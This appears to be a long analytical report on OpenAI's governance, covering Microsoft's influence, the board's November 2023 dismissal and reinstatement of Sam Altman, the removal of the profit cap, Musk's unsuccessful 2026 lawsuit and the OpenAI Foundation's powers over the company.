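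The contract had the same weakness as Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever: the people it was meant to protect were not parties to it and could not stop the companies from changing it. Musk's lawsuit, the main court challenge to the arrangement, accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the suit failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether a charity could properly accept these terms.

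### Influence that no clause mentions

Microsoft also influenced OpenAI because OpenAI needed its money and computers. In 2022 the goal that staff cited most often was $100m in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI. She testified that Altman had told her that reaching that goal was important to keep Microsoft investing. In January 2023, while OpenAI was short of computing capacity, Altman asked Nadella when he would like ChatGPT's paid subscription to start. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and OpenAI launched it on 1 February.

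The clearest example of Microsoft's influence over the nonprofit is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues. While Altman and the board negotiated his return, he and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should sit on the nonprofit's new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella testified that OpenAI's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board did have that legal right, but it was in a poor position to use it because OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft.

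Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits to support his case, so the selection probably overstates Microsoft's role. The exhibits show that Microsoft could press OpenAI to earn money sooner and could comment on who should supervise the mission, although the contract gave it neither power. None of them shows Microsoft asking OpenAI to release an unsafe model.

Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency" by leaving much of its core AI development to OpenAI, because it could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI in 2026, according to an analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft therefore had good reason to avoid a breakdown in the relationship, which helps explain why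 it accepted the Amazon deal and renegotiated.

OpenAI has since found other suppliers, but in March 2026 it still warned prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but OpenAI is still under pressure to earn revenue because it has to pay them all. Amazon is now also both an investor and a supplier, the combination that gave Microsoft its influence.

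## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Microsoft's contract left the nonprofit's board in charge of OpenAI, and on 17 November 2023 the board used that authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later the directors agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats.

### What the board could do on paper

The nonprofit's directors elected and could remove one another, so nobody outside the board could vote on its members. Under the 2019 structure, they controlled the for-profit subsidiary that employed the staff and sold ChatGPT. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors appear to have owed no duty except to the mission. Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary's equity but could not vote on the chief executive. The directors had more power than the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, who could block certain decisions but could not direct the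 company's money or staff.

Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary use of a nonprofit board's power. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified on nonprofit governance for Elon Musk's side in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

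The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur), none of whom held equity in OpenAI. Outsiders had outnumbered employees five to three in 2019, but by 2023 the numbers were equal, so the outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, which Sutskever provided.

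### Five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman, who was not told of the meeting's purpose here. They told Altman they were removing him as chief executive and as a director, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures that day.

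Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It declared its confidence in Murati and, according to Fried and Reiter, privately put considerable pressure on the board to bring Altman back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied under oath that he had demanded this. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, and other investors openly campaigned for Altman's return.

Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80bn, up from $29bn earlier in the year. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors began to pull out of such purchases after the dismissal and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

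Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The investment agreements supported that position, since they included a warning to investors that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the livestreaming site Twitch. The directors told staff in a memo that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29bn to bring Altman and others over (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).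 That would have been about $38m each if every employee had moved.

The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

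### The reasons, then and under oath

In its one-sentence public explanation, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no example, but journalists reported that they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Many observers concluded that the dispute was about safety, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also mentions safety concerns as a reason for the dismissal.

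The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the investigation but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The same day, the board reinstated Altman as a director and added three others.

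At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a recorded deposition, McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person".

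Altman disputed this, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to choose between the accounts. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

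Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman, and the witnesses had reasons to be harsh. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, while Sutskever and Murati had left to start competing companies. But CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reported that Sutskever told the court he holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7bn, so he would lose money if his evidence damaged the company. Murati had signed the letter asking for Altman's return. The four witnesses' agreement that Altman lacked candour is therefore fairly strong evidence that the directors meant what they announced.

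Safety was still relevant. Part-time directors cannot test a model themselves, so they need to trust the chief executive's account of the testing to decide whether to release it. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She also feared that the nonprofit was losing meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer, whom they asked to assume this was true, said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

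### Why control on paper was not enough

Only the directors had the formal power to decide who ran OpenAI, but others could withdraw things that the company could not replace.

| | Formal say over the chief executive | What they could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit directors | Full | Their approval |
| Staff | None | Almost all the company's expertise |
| Microsoft | None | Computing power and further money |
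| Other investors | None | The purchase of employees' shares |

Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft did not need to threaten this. Its job offers removed nearly all the risk of leaving for OpenAI's staff, who would otherwise have faced weeks of uncertainty and the loss of their shares. The directors could not have relied on non-compete agreements to keep them, because these are largely unenforceable under California law, which applies to most of the staff.

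Microsoft's offer also changed what the mission required. A director who thinks a company has become dangerous may reasonably prefer to see it destroyed if that stops the dangerous work. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have controlled OpenAI without its staff. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the mission, according to California Insider. Bringing Altman back at least kept the technology under a nonprofit, though with different directors.

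The directors had no staff of their own to gather information, and Sutskever had done much of that work himself. They had not prepared Microsoft, OpenAI's employees or the managers whose complaints they were acting on for the dismissal. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe "an evil coup". The board offered employees no evidence to counter this account. Within three days it had lost the support of Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and of Murati, whom it had chosen to run the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Murati telling Altman "Sam this is very bad" when he asked her during those days whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

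The 91% signature rate is weak evidence that the staff trusted Altman. Employees had reason to sign whether they admired him, wanted to protect their shares or thought the company would collapse without him. Murati signed although she thought he was sometimes deceptive.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of its company's directors in 2025 with far less difficulty than OpenAI's board had in dismissing Altman, although its legal rights were not obviously stronger. The foundation wanted the company to compete harder, so investors and staff had little reason to resist.

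### Amoral drift

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that OpenAI's experience was an example of amoral drift, in which market pressure pulls a company towards profit whatever its founders intended. The idea comes from *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), which models shareholders who care about the harm their company causes.

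An invented example shows why their concern has so little effect. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 while it keeps a costly ethical commitment. A bidder who plans to drop the commitment offers $110 a share, and dropping it would do outsiders $30 of harm per share. A shareholder who cares about outsiders' losses half as much as her own would weigh a $10 gain against a $15 loss and vote against the bid. Her vote will probably not decide the result, but that reduces the expected gain and loss equally, because her vote brings about either one only if it is decisive.

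Selling is different because her decision affects the harm only if her shares tip the balance. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the $15 counts for less than a cent. If the bid succeeds and people who refuse to sell do not share in the premium, she gets the $10 only by selling, so she sells. Enough shareholders like her will sell a company that most of them would have voted to keep as it was. Hart and Zingales therefore propose that shareholders vote on company policy.

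Nobody could make a takeover bid for OpenAI, because the nonprofit's control was not for sale. Tallarita argues that a rival could hire the company's employees instead. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Matteo Gatti writes that Tallarita compares Microsoft's offer to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Each employee then faced a choice like that of a shareholder in a takeover. One signature among 770 was unlikely to decide the outcome, but an employee who stayed while the others left would own shares in a company with almost no staff.

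Tallarita adds that the planners had little reason to write airtight limits on profit, since investors were putting in large sums. A company that did write them would also struggle to raise money against rivals with vaguer commitments, so over time the companies with the loosest commitments would have the most money to build with. This part of the argument does not depend on anyone's behaviour in November 2023, and it fits OpenAI's repeated renegotiation of its terms.

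*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the theory to the staff and Microsoft, who prevailed over the board, and calls them "superstakeholders". Engineers and a cloud provider can stop the work, whereas a venture fund can usually only complain or sell its stake.

Hart and Zingales's theory fits the reversal better than the dismissal. It describes directors who abandon a commitment before anyone attacks it, because they expect to lose. OpenAI's directors instead resisted, lost within a week, and gave their successors good reason not to try again. If drift followed, it more likely came through the successors' caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, and that the company became more focused on products while she was there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's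 Mistakes* quotes Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research who resigned in May 2024, as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had left in disappointment, and neither could know what the old board would have done with the same commercial opportunities.

### Was it the market or the board?

A simpler explanation is that the directors bungled a justified decision. They gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice, published no evidence and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation of their reasons from them and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Sutskever had spent a year on the evidence, and the board might have divided the opposition by showing some of it to senior staff and Microsoft beforehand.

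The dismissal might have failed even if the board had prepared better. Murati signed the letter even though she already knew of the behaviour she later described in court, and advance notice would also have given Altman time to organise. A better-prepared board could probably have held out longer or negotiated better terms, perhaps keeping more of its members, but it seems less likely that it could have kept Altman out while 91% of the staff had somewhere else to go.

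Others reply that the episode cannot illustrate a pull towards profit, because the dispute concerned honesty and had little to do with profit. The review and the testimony both support that account of the dispute. But why the directors dismissed Altman is a separate question from why they could not make the dismissal last. They may have dismissed him only for a lack of candour and still have lost to people protecting valuable shares and a $13bn partnership. If so, the episode is more worrying, because a board needs much less authority to punish dishonesty than to withhold a profitable product.

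Fried and Reiter draw almost the opposite lesson from Tallarita's, that the directors did too much. In their view, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and the episode backfired because Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to found rivals. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive they did not believe, as long as the company kept growing. The investors did not lose in the end, since the sale of employees' shares to Thrive went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80bn. Sutskever had already wanted Altman gone for a year before the dismissal and might have left anyway.

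Board Agenda reports that Tallarita did not rule out a governance design that could have worked, though he wrote that "no corporate planner has come up with one" so far. He recommends outside scrutiny of directors' decisions and some incentive for them to pursue the social goal, since independence from investors does not in itself give them a reason to do so. He also wants directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He suggests that the board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts for that, and that its more business-minded replacement may have the same problem in another form.

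*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on pay. A company could give employees share awards that grow if it meets safety goals and shrink after accidents. It could also pay them more in cash, raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. The chapter also describes problems with both ideas. Whoever measures safety would control employees' pay, a three-year award would not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous decades later, and few investors want such bonds.

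Smaller changes would have helped with the failures of November 2023. The board could have employed technical staff who reported to it and not to the chief executive. It could also have agreed with Microsoft in advance on how to handle a change of leadership, including a period in which Microsoft would not recruit OpenAI's employees. Microsoft would have had little reason to accept that restriction after 2019, when OpenAI needed its money, but it would have more reason now that OpenAI has other suppliers.

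TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that week telling investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Anthropic relies on a trust that elects directors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the trustees' power. This weakens the trustees but gives investors a way to end a dispute without a mass departure of staff. It does not address the influence of employees with valuable shares or of suppliers that are also investors, and Anthropic has both.

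## How OpenAI's profit cap was removed, 2024 to 2026

When Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, OpenAI still had its profit cap and was controlled by its nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended both. By October 2025 it had removed the cap and kept a weaker form of nonprofit control, on terms it negotiated with two state attorneys general. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in spring 2026, and the court dismissed his main claims because he had brought them too late. No court has ruled on whether the conversion was lawful.

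### Why investors wanted the cap gone

OpenAI offered later investors much lower multiples than the 100 times it had allowed in 2019. An investor who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157bn with a hypothetical cap of six times the investment would, without later dilution, reach the cap when the company was worth $942bn. AP put OpenAI's value at $852bn in May 2026, so this investor would have been close to the cap within two years. Funds that back risky companies rely on a few huge successes to pay for the failures, and a cap limits the gains from those successes.

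In an April 2025 court filing, quoted in the critics' open letter Not For Private Gain (2025), OpenAI said that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. It said its recent investors had therefore insisted on the right to withhold promised money, or take their investment back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". The largest sum at risk was SoftBank's. According to a New York Times report relayed by ProMarket, SoftBank could cut its $40bn investment to $20bn if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

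Altman's other reason, in a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), was that the cap made sense with "one dominant AGI effort" but not with many. If one company captured most of the value of AGI, a cap would stop its investors from owning a large part of the world's wealth, an outcome Altman had called "for sure not okay" in 2020. No single group of investors would get that much in a market shared by many companies, and a capped company would have to compete for investment with rivals that offer unlimited returns.

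The point about raising money is strong. But competition is a poor reason to think the cap unnecessary. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will rarely reach the cap and will lose little by accepting it. Investors who insist on removing the cap presumably think they might reach it, and any money they gain above it would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

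On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares at a "fair valuation" determined by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire staff for charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would multiply what its donors had given, which it put at $137m in cash and at least $100m in computing credits and discounts. It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

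Under this plan, the nonprofit would have become an ordinary minority shareholder in a company it had controlled. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that having a rich nonprofit on the side would make it easier for the business to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

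In April 2025 a larger group wrote to Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Hart and Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift. They argued that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its shares required the nonprofit to give up control. They said the board could already consider investors' interests whenever that served the mission, so giving up control would only add the freedom to consider them at the mission's expense.

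The signatories also rejected OpenAI's appeal to competition. OpenAI reaching AGI first helps humanity only if it would handle AGI better than its competitors, and the main reason to expect that was the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. OpenAI's best reply is that a company without enough money cannot influence how AGI turns out. That supports offering investors better terms, but supports ending nonprofit control only if investors would otherwise have refused to invest.

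### What a charity may sell

Under charity law, directors making such a deal must get fair value for the charitable asset, because selling for less would transfer charitable property to private buyers. The deal must also further the charity's purpose, and a high price does not prove that it does.

The letter relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision about a family foundation. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is much narrower than doing good in general. The signatories compared the December plan to a nonprofit dedicated to safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

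The comparison overstates the strength of OpenAI's position, because the Manhattan Project had no close rival and OpenAI had several. A nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could also have paid for safety research and independent testing across the whole industry, which might have done more for the mission than controlling one company. But OpenAI did not propose to spend the money that way.

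### Musk's offer for the nonprofit's assets

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4bn for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days and said the company was not for sale. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI later called the bid a sham.

Whether or not it was a sham, Musk's bid put the directors in an awkward position. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites January press reports that put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30bn. A board would struggle to defend that as fair value after refusing more than three times as much. Directors may turn down a higher bid if the buyer would harm the mission, and they had reason to fear that a rival would. But if control mattered too much to the mission to sell to Musk, it was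 hard to justify the nonprofit handing it to OpenAI's own investors.

The nonprofit's planned stake grew after Musk's bid. In September 2025 Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that it would exceed $100bn, and at the closing it was worth about $130bn. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's own growth. The reported $30bn was 19% of the company at the October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the $340bn that OpenAI was seeking in January. At the $500bn valuation of October 2025, those percentages would have been worth $44bn to $96bn. The other $34bn to $86bn came from a larger percentage, which the nonprofit received while giving up less control than the December plan required. Musk's bid, the attorneys general and the critics probably all helped, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

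### The reversal and the closing

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, credited conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of both attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a benefit corporation, with ordinary shares replacing the capped interests. Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

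SoftBank accepted the new plan. Altman said it had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30bn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). Other investors were expected to supply the rest of the $40bn. The critics had therefore been right that investors could have simpler shares while the nonprofit kept control. SoftBank may have cared mostly about removing the cap, or expected little trouble from a nonprofit board after the events of November 2023.

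The announcement left open how much control the nonprofit would have. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, told ProMarket that a nonprofit with a minority of the shares would need outsize voting rights on AI development. Microsoft had not yet approved the plan, and negotiations continued until October.

OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new benefit corporation. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). The Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to intervene on safety. It gave up its claim to all profit above the caps and received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

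### What the claim above the caps was worth

Matt Levine estimated the old caps at $272bn. On that estimate, if the company eventually pays out a total of *V*, the nonprofit would have received roughly *V* − $272bn under its old right (ignoring small payments along the way) and would receive 0.26*V* from its new stake. The two are equal when *V* is $272bn ÷ 0.74, or about $368bn. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if the total is lower and loses if it is higher.

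If the caps rose by the reported 20% a year for ten years, they would grow from $272bn to $1.68tn, and the break-even point would rise to about $2.3tn. The last row of the table uses the $30.9tn estimate of OpenAI's value based on Korinek's models of AGI.

| Total the company pays out | Old right, caps fixed | Old right, caps after ten rises | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $28bn | 0 | $78bn |
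| $500bn | $228bn | 0 | $130bn |
| $1tn | $728bn | 0 | $260bn |
| $5tn | $4.7tn | $3.3tn | $1.3tn |
| $30.9tn | $30.6tn | $29.2tn | $8.0tn |

The table leaves out the warrant, any dilution of the 26%, and investors who would have joined after 2025 under the old terms. Those investors' capped returns would have come ahead of the nonprofit's claim.

The case for the exchange is that the nonprofit traded a distant claim that would be paid last for shares that have value in every outcome. OpenAI said that independent financial advisers supported the size of the stake. Investors might also have refused to fund OpenAI if it kept its caps, and if it had then run out of money, the nonprofit's right to excess profits would have been worthless.

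Critics answer that nearly all the value of the old right lay in the unlikely outcomes at the bottom of the table. Suppose the company will end up worth either $250bn or, in the AGI case, $30.9tn. The exchange gains the nonprofit $65bn in the first case and costs it more than $21tn in the second, whether or not the caps rise. The nonprofit therefore loses on average if the chance of the AGI case is above about 0.3%. OpenAI could hardly treat that chance as negligible, since it wrote in 2019 that, if successful, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to its investors and staff.

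This calculation assumes that removing the cap did not affect the chance of success. If the caps were fixed and the chance of success under them was 1%, the conversion would have had to raise it to about 3% for the nonprofit to break even. Losing SoftBank's second $20bn would have hurt OpenAI, but it is hard to say whether it would have reduced the chance of success by that much. A greater chance that OpenAI builds AGI also does not necessarily mean a greater chance that AGI benefits humanity, which is the nonprofit's purpose.

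The warrant is meant to recover some of the loss. Its trigger is equivalent to share price growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair. In the $30.9tn case, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake to about 99% to match the value of its old right under fixed caps. Not For Private Gain considers it unlikely that the stake and the warrant together match the old right's expected value.

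### What control was worth

Control is even harder to price. Buyers of ordinary companies pay extra for control because they can use it to increase profits, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit held control so it could refuse them. In the invented example of the early release, a board that delays the model costs investors an expected $5bn and spares outsiders an expected $50bn. No profit-seeking buyer would pay for the power to prevent that loss to outsiders, because none of the benefit would go to the buyer. Any market price, including Musk's $97.4bn bid, therefore leaves out the part of control's value that the charity existed to protect.

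According to the April letter, the December plan put no dollar value on control, since the nonprofit would only exchange its economic interest for shares. The final deal avoided most of this problem by leaving the nonprofit with some control. However, the nonprofit could direct the company's management before October 2025, and afterwards its powers were largely limited to appointing directors and overseeing safety. OpenAI announced no separate price for the control the nonprofit gave up.

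### Why two attorneys general could act

ProMarket reported that OpenAI's directors had approved the plan and that experts doubted Musk had standing to challenge it. So only the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets, had clear power to enforce the directors' duty to the public.

The two attorneys general used their authority to bargain with OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, they filed court papers to protect the public interest in the new structure rather than to block the deal, as Musk had sought to do. Jennings hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Co. Her spokesperson said that the state rarely intervenes this way, and that such cases usually concern nonprofit hospitals.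 In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions on safety, governance and oversight.

If the states had sued to block the deal and won, OpenAI would have kept its old structure, but some investors could then have demanded their money back, which would have damaged the charity's main asset. If the states had lost, they would have had no conditions to enforce. A trial could also have taken years, while OpenAI's deadline at the end of 2025 gave it a strong reason to make concessions. By negotiating, the states secured continuing duties, such as regular meetings and advance notice of major changes, that a court ruling on the deal might not have included.

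Because the attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal, no judge heard evidence on whether $130bn was a fair price, and the public never saw the valuations that the states' advisers examined. Their agreement did not establish that the deal was lawful. They can still sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Musk's claims

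Musk first sued in early 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that his $38m in donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by building a profit-making business, and that they had enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30bn.

Elon Musk asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and order damages payable to charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put the damages sought at $150bn, while *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) put them at $134bn. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in March 2025 to halt the conversion before trial, so OpenAI had already completed it when the trial began.

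OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. According to Michigan Public (2026), they also said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and had sued because he could not control the company.

### The verdict

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took about two hours to reach a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026. They found that Musk had missed the deadlines for suing, so they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether anyone had profited unjustly. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

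International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported cut-off dates of August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The August 2021 date is three years before Musk filed the federal suit, and the November 2021 date is three years before he added Microsoft to it. The jurors concluded that any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates. Their verdict therefore concerned events years before OpenAI removed the cap, and it did not decide whether the exchange of October 2025 was fair or lawful.

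The deadlines for suing make it difficult to enforce a charity's mission. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, so a donor who sued in 2019, when the nonprofit still had full control and the cap was still in place, could easily have lost for lack of harm, while one who waited until the harm was obvious could lose for suing too late. Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the duties of nonprofits.

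### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. He could not do so immediately, because the trial had covered only part of the case. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal without waiting for the rest. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case up to 10 August, reports that she had not done so and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. (Musk's company xAI did go to the Ninth Circuit that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

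An appeal by Musk would be difficult because whether he sued too late is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on facts. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. The jury was only advisory, so an appeals court would review her decision, not the jury's. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), said that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. If Musk won on the deadlines, the most likely result would be further proceedings on the claims themselves, not an immediate ruling on the conversion.

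The rest of the case concerns competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted it, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. OpenAI has brought counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. On 1 July she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate every claim without a final judgment, which according to the latest account includes the charitable-trust claims. A settlement could end the lawsuit before any court decides whether OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to give up what it did.

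## The OpenAI Foundation's powers since October 2025 and how it has used them

Musk's lawsuit has not undone the conversion, so OpenAI still operates under the structure it completed in October 2025. At closing, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft held 27%. But the Foundation appoints all the company's directors, and a committee of its board can stop the release of a model.

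### Shares that appoint the board

These appointments depend on Class N shares, a special class that only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object, confirms that the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. It can also remove them. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's board. Others own the remaining 74% of the economic rights, which Fortune (2026) wrongly described as the Foundation having "ceded 74% control".

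The Class N shares also give the Foundation vetoes. Without its written approval, the company cannot change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors. Investors with a majority of the votes therefore cannot drop the mission by themselves, whereas in an ordinary benefit corporation they could.

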